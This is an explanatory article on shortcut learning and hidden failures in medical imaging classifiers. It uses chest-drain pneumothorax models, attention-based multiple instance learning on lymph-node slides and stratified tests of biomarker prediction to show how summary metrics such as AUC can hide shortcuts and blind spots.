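# Shortcut learning and region-level auditing in medical imaging AI

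## How medical imaging models are trained and scored

Medical imaging models, today mostly deep neural networks, make predictions about disease from images of patients or their tissue. For example, a model might estimate whether a chest radiograph shows fluid around the lungs, or whether a lymph node contains cancer cells that have spread from the breast. Developers train a model on labelled images and then score it on images not used in training. This scoring can fail to detect shortcut learning, in which the model predicts the label from something that accompanies the disease in the collected data, such as the make of the scanner, rather than from the disease itself. Region-level auditing uses various tests to establish which parts of an image a model's prediction depends on.

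### What training rewards

A classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes an image and returns a score p between 0 and 1, which developers interpret as the probability that the label y is 1 (disease) and not 0 (no disease). Training changes the parameters in small steps so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For a single image it is

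loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A diseased image with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total loss, and the same image with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over all the training images. Training on that average alone is called empirical risk minimisation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses it as the baseline for comparing remedies for shortcuts.

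The loss formula uses only the model's score and the label. It doesn't account for which part of the image produced the score or why that part is associated with the label. A shadow at the base of the lung and a hospital's lettering in the corner of the film therefore lower the loss equally if they separate the two classes equally well.

Training may even favour the lettering. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for taking the small steps, leans towards simple functions. They illustrate this with a toy task in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom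 right. The network easily sorted new images with the same layout. When the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the position. Shape, the number of white pixels and position all fitted the training images, and the data did not indicate that shape was the intended rule.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) introduced the term shortcut learning for a phenomenon that already had other names. These include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard test data but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set. Developers usually create standard test data by randomly splitting one collection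 of images into a training set and a test set. Both sets then follow the same distribution (i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed), so a cue that predicts the label in one also predicts it in the other. Their medical example is a pneumonia model that recognised which hospital had taken an X-ray, partly from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions.

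Müller and Berens define shortcut learning slightly differently, as a model's use of correlations that are predictive in the training data but have no causal relation to the target task. They name acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as common origins. The two definitions usually cover the same cues, but not always. For example, tissue altered by a nearby tumour is not itself tumour, but the disease caused the change, which may predict the label just as well at another hospital. As a working definition for the usual cases, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand, is not the finding the model should detect, and may stop predicting the label elsewhere.

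### Radiographs and whole slide images

A radiograph is small enough for a network to process whole. Müller and Berens trained on 100,014 frontal chest radiographs from CheXpert, a public collection, after resizing and cropping each to 320 by 320 pixels, or about 100,000 pixels. The network receives the image with its layout intact, including any lettering, tubes or markers in the frame.

A whole slide image, the digital scan of a microscope slide, is about thirty thousand times larger. In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024), Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues used CAMELYON16, a public set of 399 lymph-node slides on which pathologists have outlined every breast cancer metastasis. They separated tissue from bare glass by colour saturation and cut the tissue into non-overlapping square patches 128 micrometres wide. The average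 slide gave 10,250 patches (standard deviation 6,672). Each patch is roughly 550 pixels wide at the resolution of these scans, so the tissue on an average slide covers about three billion pixels.

Researchers choose the patch size. *nnMIL* (2025), a framework for training slide models, cuts patches 1,024, 512 or 256 pixels wide, depending on magnification. Each covers a square about 256 micrometres wide, four times the area of the patches Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used. An audit that removes or adds patches cannot resolve anything smaller than one patch.

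Outlines like those in CAMELYON16 are expensive, and most slides come with one label for the whole specimen. Multiple instance learning (MIL) trains models on such labels. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) treat a slide as a bag of patches, each with its own unknown label. The bag is negative if all its patches are negative, and positive otherwise. This rule suits metastasis well, since one cluster of tumour cells makes a node positive. It suits labels such as survival time less well, because survival may depend on many kinds of tissue together.

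Slide-level labels leave a model a lot of freedom in choosing which patches to rely on. The CAMELYON16 training set that Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used had 243 slides, each with one yes-or-no label. At the average patch count, those slides contain about 2.5 million patches.

### Attention-based MIL, step by step

First, an encoder, a network that processes each patch i separately, turns the patch into a list of numbers hᵢ, called its features. The encoder is now usually a foundation model, a network pretrained on very many images so that developers can reuse its features for many tasks. The encoder Phikon produces 768 numbers per patch, UNI produces 1,024, and REMEDIS produces 4,096. Chanda and Madiraju (2026), in *MOSAIC*, compared 12 patch encoders and six slide encoders, which condense a whole slide into a single list. The patch encoders represented the same tissue in only moderately similar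 ways. On an index where 1 means the same geometry, the average pair scored 0.56 at low magnification and 0.50 at high magnification on one of the two slide collections. Two slide models with the same training labels but different encoders therefore start from different features, and there is no strong reason to expect them to learn the same cues.

Developers often freeze the encoder and train only the components after it. *Attention-based multiple instance learning for predominant growth pattern prediction in lung adenocarcinoma* (2026) compares five pathology foundation models, both frozen and after further training on labelled patches, each followed by an attention-based MIL model.

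The attention step comes next. A small network gives each patch a raw score sᵢ, and a second formula turns the raw scores into attention weights aᵢ:

sᵢ = w · tanh(V hᵢ)

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here w and V are parameters that training adjusts, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the patches of the slide. The weights are therefore positive and sum to 1. (Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used a common variant, gated attention, which multiplies the tanh term by a second learned term before applying w.) The slide feature z is the weighted average of the patch features, and a last small classifier g turns it into the score for the slide:

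z = Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ

p = g(z)

Training compares p with the slide's label through the cross-entropy loss and adjusts w, V and g together.

Suppose a slide has three patches with raw scores of 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the first patch gets 79 per cent of the weight and the other two share the rest. With seven more patches that score 0, the first patch's share falls to 45 per cent. On a slide of 10,250 patches, with all the others scoring 0, its share would be less than a tenth of one per cent, and it would need a raw score of about 9.2 to keep half the weight. A network can learn to give scores that high, but whether it does so for every kind of tumour patch has to be tested.

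The order of the patches does not affect the result, because each raw score depends only on its own patch and a sum is the same in any order. The model also does not need a fixed number of patches, because z is an average and has the same length for a biopsy of 500 patches as for a section of 20,000. Adding or removing tissue therefore leaves a valid input, though it can change the score, as the three-patch example shows. A model of this kind also has no record of which patches were next to each other, apart from what each patch shows within its own borders. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues built their auditing method, HIPPO, on these properties, since a slide with some patches deleted is still a valid input.

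Before 2018, most MIL models took the mean or maximum over patches. Ilse and colleagues replaced these fixed rules with trainable weights, partly to improve accuracy and partly in the hope that high weights would show pathologists which patches were responsible for a positive result. Later work has cast doubt on whether the weights do this.

### Sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy and AUC

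A threshold converts a model's score into a decision, and moving it changes both sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should depend on the harms of false positives and false negatives. For a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, they cite a threshold of 10 per cent, at which surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues count a slide as positive when its score is above 0.5.

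Suppose that a model has classified 100 lymph-node slides, 20 of them with metastasis, as follows.

| | Metastasis present | Metastasis absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 15 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) |
| Model negative | 5 (false negatives) | 76 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased slides that the model labels positive, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. Specificity is the share of healthy slides that it labels negative, here 76 of 80, or 0.95. Accuracy, the share of all slides that it labels correctly, is 0.91. This overstates the model's performance, because a program that labeled every slide negative would still score 0.80. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging sensitivity and specificity, which gives 0.85 for the model and 0.50 for the all-negative program. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for scoring image analysis, notes that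 accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when the classes are the same size.

The AUC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The 20 diseased and 80 healthy slides form 1,600 such pairs, so if the diseased slide scores higher in 1,504 of them, the AUC is 0.94. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. AUC stands for area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity over all possible thresholds. This area equals the pairwise probability. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, dividing every score by 100 leaves it unchanged, even though hardly any patient would then cross a sensible threshold. Van Calster and colleagues still recommend that every study report the AUC, but they say there is no value above which a model should be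 called useful.

Each of these aggregate metrics summarises a whole test set in one number. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), by a consortium of 62 experts, warns that such pooling can lose important information. The origin of the test set also matters. Internal validation uses test cases from the same population as the training data, while external validation, in Van Calster and colleagues' usage, uses cases from a different place, time or setting. For an imaging model, this usually means hospitals that supplied none of its training images.

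### Shortcuts, blind spots, and two tests for a region

A blind spot is a kind of tissue, lesion or patient on which a model fails although its average score is high. It differs from a shortcut, which lets a model reach the right answer from the wrong cue. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, add that the cases in a blind spot must share something a person can describe. For example, the model has a blind spot for small metastases if all five missed slides in the table contain metastases less than a millimetre across, but five random misses would not count as a blind spot.

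Shortcuts and blind spots can occur separately. A model can rely entirely on tumour cells and still miss small groups of them, and a model that depends on ink marks can be right on every slide as long as pathologists keep marking slides the same way. But a model that uses a shortcut may well have a blind spot for patients in whom the shortcut is missing or reversed. An auditor with a list of subgroups can look for blind spots by scoring the model on each one separately, while finding a shortcut requires evidence about what the prediction depends on.

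For cues that occupy a definite part of the image, two tests supply such evidence. A necessity test removes a region and checks whether the prediction disappears. A sufficiency test keeps only that region, or adds it to a normal image, and checks whether the prediction appears. Both require a counterfactual image, a copy in which one thing has changed. On lymph-node slides, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested necessity by deleting every patch that touched a pathologist's outline of tumour. The remaining tissue contains no annotated metastasis, so the correct prediction is negative, and the share of negative predictions is a specificity. To test sufficiency, they kept only the deleted patches. They also added the tumour patches from each of 49 positive slides to each of 80 normal slides, making 3,920 artificial positives. In both sufficiency tests the correct prediction is positive, and the share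 of positive predictions is a sensitivity.

A region can pass one test and fail the other. If a model responds both to tumour and to the altered tissue around it, the tumour may be sufficient for a positive prediction but not necessary, because the surrounding tissue produces the same prediction on its own. A slide with two separate metastases can give the same result without any shortcut, because removing one leaves the other to trigger the prediction. The deletion therefore has to cover all the annotated tumour at once.

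### Four views on how to check a model

Some researchers judge a model mainly by its performance on patients from new hospitals and on separate groups of patients. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar position from a panel of 37 experts, who rated generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers and explainability as only recommended. Others want a specialist to inspect a heatmap, which colours each part of the image by an importance score, and judge whether the model relied on plausible tissue or anatomy. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues hold that an auditor should alter regions and measure the change in the prediction, because an importance score alone does not establish that a region has any influence. Still others look for cues that have no specific location, such as the scanner or the patient's sex.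 These cues can leave traces across the whole image, so tests that work region by region can miss them.

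## How a high score can hide a shortcut or a blind spot

### A model that sees only chest drains

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on a radiograph. Suppose a test set has 100 patients with a pneumothorax, 80 of whom already have a drain, and 100 healthy patients without one. A model that detects only drains gives the 80 treated patients a high score and guesses for everyone else.

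The AUC counts pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. In 80 per cent of the pairs the ill patient has a drain and gets the higher score. In the other 20 per cent neither patient has a drain, and the ill patient scores higher half the time. This gives

AUC = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

On the 20 untreated patients alone, the AUC is 0.50. These are the patients who need the model, since doctors have already found the pneumothorax in the other 80.

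The same sum works for any division of the ill patients into groups. As long as the healthy patients stay the same, the overall AUC is the average of the groups' AUCs, weighted by each group's share of the ill patients. For a cue that is simply present or absent, the formula reduces to

AUC = 0.5 + (t − f) / 2

where t is the share of ill patients with the cue and f is the share of healthy patients with it. If 20 per cent of the healthy patients had drains for some other reason, the AUC of the drain model would fall from 0.90 to 0.80.

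### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case much like this one. The paper uses "hidden stratification" to mean that a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may do much worse than its overall score suggests. The team examined a public model trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 frontal chest radiographs from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set as with or without a drain and scored the two groups separately.

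| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity at a specificity of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.85 |

About 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. If the cases with and without drains were compared with the same negative cases, the overall AUC should be about 0.91 (0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77), not 0.87. Either the two groups had different negatives or the 80 per cent describes a different set of images. In either case, the gap between the AUC of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one is large.

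The gap does not prove that the model relied on drains, because the cases without drains may simply have been harder. Untreated pneumothoraces are often small, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that radiologists commonly miss them. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) reported more direct evidence in *Slicing Through Bias*. The models they trained on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain, in both datasets and both sexes. This happened even for patients without a pneumothorax, which the difficulty of detecting small pneumothoraces cannot explain.

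The same experiments explained an earlier finding that pneumothorax models performed differently on men and women even after training on equal numbers of each. In the CheXpert sample, about half of the pneumothorax patients of either sex had a drain. Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0 per cent of men and 14.7 per cent of women had a drain. By the formula above, a model that detected only drains would have an AUC of about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, with no biological difference involved. When Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of drains between the sexes, the difference in their models' AUC was no longer statistically significant.

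Not every pneumothorax model performs worse on images without a chest drain. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial product trained on labels for 124 findings, including a separate label for chest drains. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax, which does not push the heart and windpipe aside, was 0.981 overall and 0.986 on images without a drain. The product's seller funded the study, only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. Still, labelling drains separately encourages a model to distinguish them from the disease, and the result fits that explanation.

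### Why a random split does not expose a shortcut

Suppose developers have 200 pneumothorax patients, 160 of them with drains, and 200 healthy patients. They train on a random half and test on the other. Each half has about 80 drains among its 100 ill patients, so the drain model scores about 0.90 on both. Repeating the random split gives about the same score, and a larger collection would only make the 0.90 estimate more precise. The score correctly describes how well drains predict the label in this collection.

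The score changes only when the link between drain and label changes. At a hospital where 20 per cent of pneumothorax patients have a drain at the time of the radiograph, the same model has an AUC of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. In an emergency department where patients have not yet received drains, its AUC is 0.50. This dependence is a main argument for testing models at new hospitals and on each patient group separately.

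Random splits have a second weakness that is easier to fix. If developers split the data by image instead of by patient, nearly identical images of one patient can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising the patient. *More slices, less truth*, on the classification of magnetic resonance images, reports that studies with randomly chosen test images usually reach accuracies above 95 per cent, while studies that keep patients separate reach 60 to 90 per cent. The comparison is rough because the studies also differ in their tasks. Splitting by patient removes this leakage but doesn't remove the chest drain shortcut, because the drain predicts the label equally well in two random groups of patients.

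### Beer, refried beans and knee radiographs

Hill and colleagues (2024) at Dartmouth Health, a hospital network in New Hampshire, tested how well a model could perform on a task with no plausible medical content. They used knee radiographs from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. They trained models to predict whether a patient abstained from beer or from refried beans (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*), using over 25,000 radiographs (Popular Science, *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*). The models were ResNet18 networks, a small standard design. Their AUCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer (Health Imaging, *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*).

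These scores are modest, although some of the coverage called the models highly accurate. They are still well above 0.5, and the researchers ruled out chance. A likely explanation is that the models recognised where each radiograph was taken. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, an earlier conference paper from the same team (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a ResNet18 identified the clinical centre from the radiograph with over 95 per cent accuracy, and patients differed considerably between centres. If two centres are the same size, and 70 per cent of patients at one and 30 per cent at the other drink beer, a model that recognises only the centre has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.70, close to the figure for beer.

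The centre is probably only part of the explanation. When the researchers tried to remove differences such as X-ray manufacturer and site, the models picked up other patterns, and Dartmouth Health describes the attempts as only marginally successful. The models could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Knee images may also contain traces of age, sex and weight, all of which are related to diet.

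An AUC above 0.5 on new images from the same source is therefore evidence that something in the image correlates with the label in that source, but not that the image shows what the label names. A higher AUC doesn't establish this either. The beer model's 0.73 is not far below the 0.77 that the ChestX-ray14 model reached on pneumothorax patients without drains. Telling the two cases apart requires medical knowledge from outside the test, such as the fact that a pneumothorax can be visible on a radiograph.

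The study shows that a model can learn such variables, but its authors, quoted in Health Imaging, acknowledge that this ability "merely establishes potential". A network trained to grade arthritis might not use the clinical centre at all, particularly if the signs of arthritis are easy to learn. An auditor has to test that network to find out whether it does.

### Blind spots in small groups

The weighted average also shows how little a blind spot affects the AUC. Suppose that 5 per cent of positive slides have their tumour in a kind of tissue where a model ranks at random, and that its AUC on the remaining positives is 0.99. The total is

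AUC = 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 0.966

Most readers would consider 0.966 an excellent result. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the positives can lower the AUC by at most about 0.05, so even if the model ranked every slide in the blind spot below every healthy slide, the AUC would still be 0.94. In a test set of 49 positive and 80 negative slides, an AUC near 0.966 has a standard error of about 0.02 by the usual approximation. The drop from 0.99 to 0.966 is barely larger than that, so a developer could easily attribute it to chance.

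Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a milder blind spot in a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures, but only 90.0 per cent of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1 per cent of the 81 they classed as cervical, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. The differences in sensitivity were statistically significant, but the differences in AUC were not. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports a higher risk of false negatives for architectural distortion, a puckering of the breast tissue without a distinct lump. The risk remained higher after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age.

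Scarce training data can cause such gaps, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment with everyday photographs. They trained a network to recognise broad categories, such as marine mammals, after removing three-quarters of the dolphins from its training images. Accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by 4 percentage points, from 69 to 65 per cent, while accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 points, from 78 to 64 per cent. A developer who tracked only the category score would have seen a drop less than a third as large as the one on dolphins.

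All these groups have names, so an auditor can score them once someone has labelled them. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, looked for groups that hospital records do not contain. They sorted chest radiographs into clusters by how much fine and coarse detail each image held, which depends partly on the equipment, and computed the AUC within each cluster. The AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same size with the same mix of ill and healthy patients, in some cases nearly twice as much. The comparison with random groups is essential because a small group's AUC varies by chance. Differences in visible appearance or demographics did not readily explain the variation, so the clusters are not quite blind spots in Plumb and colleagues' sense.

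### What a small test set can rule out

Suppose that a model detects all 49 positive slides in the CAMELYON16 test set. Its measured sensitivity is 1.00, but its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of 49 detections in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁹. The one-sided 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)⁴⁹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.059

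A model that detects all 49 positives in a test could still miss almost 6 per cent of metastases, which is the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate. Dividing 3 by the number of positives gives nearly the same figure. To bring the bound below 1 per cent, a developer would need 299 positives with no misses.

Blind spots are much harder to rule out. If 5 per cent of metastases lie in a difficult kind of tissue, a test set of 49 positives will contain two or three of them on average, and about 8 per cent of such test sets will contain none. If the model detects two out of two, the upper bound on its miss rate in that tissue is still 78 per cent. Lowering that bound to under 5 per cent requires 59 positives from that tissue without a miss. A developer who collects slides at random would need about 1,200 positives overall to get that many, so it is far cheaper to collect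 the difficult cases deliberately.

Published subgroup results have the same weakness. The sensitivity of 90.0 per cent on 38 subtle hip fractures means about 34 were detected, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 75 to 97 per cent. Seah and colleagues tested their commercial model on 49 patients with tension pneumothorax, a dangerous condition in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe aside. The AUC was 0.997, and it was slightly higher for patients without drains. They suggest this odd improvement is due to the small number of cases, and they call for a larger test.

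These bounds also assume that the test patients are a random sample of the patients the model will be used on, with no patient counted twice. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* reports no errors on an internal test of brain images of rare neurological diseases. The researchers had removed duplicate files, but without patient identifiers they could not confirm that the training and test images came from different people. In that situation, the number of test images overstates the amount of independent evidence, so the true bound is looser than the calculated one.

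### Balanced accuracy and calibration

Other summary figures have the same defect as the AUC. Balanced accuracy, for example, corrects for unequal numbers of ill and healthy patients, but not for unequal numbers of treated and untreated patients among the ill. In the chest-drain example, a model that labels a patient positive whenever it finds a drain has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 1.00, so its balanced accuracy is 0.90. On the untreated patients, its sensitivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.50.

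A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that 30 per cent of the patients with a score of 0.3 have the disease. A model that uses a shortcut can easily be calibrated too. The 80 patients with drains all have a pneumothorax, as do 20 (17 per cent) of the other 120. If the drain model gives the first group a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.17, its calibration is perfect, although it cannot tell an untreated patient from a healthy one.

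Olesen and colleagues prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's score and the label, because it reflects both ranking and calibration and can be compared across clusters of different sizes. Lower is better, and a model that gives everyone 0.5 gets 0.25. The drain model gets 0.083 over all 200 patients, which looks good. The problem appears only when the groups are scored separately. Over the 120 patients without drains, the model gets 0.139, exactly what it would get by ignoring the images and giving each patient the group's average rate.

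Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, computed several of these figures separately for each finding. They asked five vision–language models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs, with 432 positive and 432 negative cases for each of seven findings. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces. Qwen2.5-VL was right on half of the pneumothorax questions but had an average confidence of 97.6 per cent, so a calibration check on that finding exposes the failure.

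Those two models are weak evidence that averages hide failures, because their overall accuracies were 0.518 and 0.534, barely above chance. MedGemma, the most accurate of the five at 0.698, is a better example. Its balanced accuracy was 0.63 on atelectasis, the partial collapse of lung tissue, and 0.66 on pneumothorax. It detected 95 per cent of atelectasis cases but also reported the condition in 68 per cent of the images without it. It missed 62 per cent of pneumothoraces.

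## The case for testing on new hospitals and separated patient groups

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues reported an early large test of this kind in 2018, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. Geirhos and colleagues take their medical example, the model with the metal token, from this study. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained a model on the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

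Much of the difference probably comes from the rates of pneumonia at the two sources, which were 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai and 1.2 per cent at the NIH. A program that gave every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one would have had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set without detecting any pneumonia. A neural network can easily tell the sources apart. One that the researchers trained to do so was right on more than 99.9 per cent of images. In Indiana all the images came from one hospital network, so identifying the source gave no advantage.

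Zech and colleagues checked this explanation by building training sets in which only the pneumonia rates differed between the two sources. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other, the AUC on internal test images rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. They could show this without knowing which pixels identified the hospital, because they tested on a third hospital where the link between source and disease was absent.

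### Why some researchers prefer tests to explanations

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues from this kind of evidence that doctors should not rely on explanations when making decisions about an individual patient, and that regulators should not make explainability a condition for using a model. It recommends thorough internal and external validation instead.

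Part of their argument is that a heatmap may highlight the lower part of a lung without indicating which property of that region mattered. The network might have responded to the cloudiness of the tissue, the edge of the heart or a difference in exposure. The viewer has to guess, and people tend to assume the model used the feature they would have used. The heatmap also only approximates the model and has errors of its own. A doctor therefore has to judge two uncertain things, the prediction and the heatmap, usually without an estimate of how often the heatmap is wrong.

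Ghassemi and colleagues compare testing these models with testing medicines. Doctors have long prescribed paracetamol although pharmacologists only partly understand how it works, because trials established that it relieves pain and at what doses it is safe. On this view, a model is good enough if it performs well in every hospital and patient group where it will be used, whatever its internal workings. A model that misses a third of pneumonias is inadequate even if it highlights the right part of the lung. Ghassemi and colleagues do accept explanations as a tool for developers looking for faults across many images.

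Outside tests are also practical, because a hospital can run them on a commercial product without access to its parameters and can compare several products on the same terms. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported a comparison of seven products for chest radiographs in which sensitivity ranged from 20.8 to 77.8 per cent and specificity from 58.9 to 98.4 per cent. Some of that spread may come from the thresholds the manufacturers chose, but those thresholds are part of the product a hospital buys.

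Testing at new hospitals and separating results by patient group work best together. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) describes a test of RBfracture, a commercial product for finding broken bones in the limbs, on 500 consecutive patients at each of three hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Overall sensitivity was 80 to 86 per cent, but for the wrist and hand it was 75 per cent at one hospital and 91 to 94 per cent at the others. Splitting the results only by hospital would have hidden this gap.

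### Predicting mutations from routine slides

The most extensive recent work on separated groups concerns biomarkers, molecular properties of a tumour that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories measure them by sequencing the tumour's DNA or staining its tissue with antibodies. Many developers have trained models to predict them from ordinary slides stained with haematoxylin and eosin, which are cheap and already exist for almost every cancer patient. Pathologists generally cannot recognise a particular mutation on such a slide, so a specialist has little to compare a heatmap with. This makes the task well suited to testing on new hospitals and separated patient groups.

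Dawood and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, analysed slides from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They tested existing designs, including CLAM, an attention-based MIL model, and SlideGraph, which connects patches into a graph. For each model, they checked whether accuracy held up when related properties of the tumour stayed the same. Their standard, as described in The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026), was that an ideal model predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on the tissue.

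Biomarkers can occur together. Colorectal cancers with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, often also carry a mutation in the gene BRAF. A model trained to predict the BRAF mutation can therefore score well by detecting the tissue changes that accompany MSI. Doctors treat MSI with immune checkpoint inhibitors, but they treat the BRAF V600E mutation with drugs that block BRAF and related signals. Dawood and colleagues point out that a model that confuses the two could lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment, even if its overall AUC is high. Their models for each of these biomarkers lost much of their AUC when the researchers separated patients by the other biomarker.

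### One stratified test, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to predict mutations in TP53, a gene that normally restrains cell division, from slides of 200 endometrial cancers. Pathologists have graded each tumour by how abnormal it looks under the microscope. The numbers here are invented.

| | TP53 mutated | TP53 not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| High grade | 70 | 30 |
| Low grade | 10 | 90 |

The auditor first measures how strongly grade and mutation are associated. The odds of a mutation are 70 to 30 in high-grade tumours and 10 to 90 in low-grade ones, so the odds ratio is (70 × 90) / (30 × 10) = 21. A value of 1 would mean no association. Dawood and colleagues calculated such ratios for many pairs of properties and used Fisher's exact test, corrected for the number of pairs, to identify associations unlikely to be due to chance. Each property with such an association became a stratification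 variable for the model being audited.

Next the auditor calculates the AUC over all patients. Suppose the model detects only grade. There are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs of one mutated and one unmutated tumour. In 6,300 of them the mutated tumour is high-grade and the other low-grade, so the model ranks them correctly. In 300 pairs the grades are the other way round and the model is wrong. In the remaining 3,000 both tumours have the same grade and the model guesses. This gives

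AUC = (6,300 × 1 + 300 × 0 + 3,000 × 0.5) / 9,600 ≈ 0.81

The auditor then repeats the calculation within each stratum, comparing tumours only with others of the same grade. This removes all the easy pairs, and this model's AUC is 0.50 for both high-grade and low-grade tumours. A model that detected some effect of the mutation beyond grade would still have an AUC above 0.50.

A drop in AUC within a stratum may be due to chance, so the auditor needs a permutation test. In a simple version, a program shuffles the grade labels among the 200 patients, recalculates the AUC in the group now labelled high-grade, and repeats this thousands of times. The shuffled groups are the same size as the real one but unrelated to grade. In this example, almost all of them would give an AUC between about 0.74 and 0.88, so an AUC of 0.50 in the real high-grade group would be very strong evidence that the model's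 performance depends on grade.

The last comparison is with a baseline that uses only the pathologist's grade, with no image model. In this example the baseline also scores 0.81, so the network adds nothing. The real figures are less extreme. According to the University of Warwick's release about the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, deep learning models reached just over 80 per cent on certain biomarkers, compared with about 75 per cent from grade alone. The release calls these accuracy scores, though the study's main measure is the AUC. In the release, co-author Kim Branson of the drug company GSK argues that a model that predicts no better than grade has merely automated a shortcut.

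### What happened within the strata

For endometrial cancer, the researchers trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection, and validated externally on a second collection, CPTAC. The table shows the AUC for predicting TP53 mutations with two models built on TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on 330,000 whole slide images and their pathology reports. One model predicted only TP53 mutations, while the other predicted several biomarkers at once.

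| Model and test data | All cases | High-grade cases |
|---|---|---|
| Single-biomarker model, TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Multi-biomarker model, TCGA | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Single-biomarker model, CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Multi-biomarker model, CPTAC | 0.74 | 0.60 |

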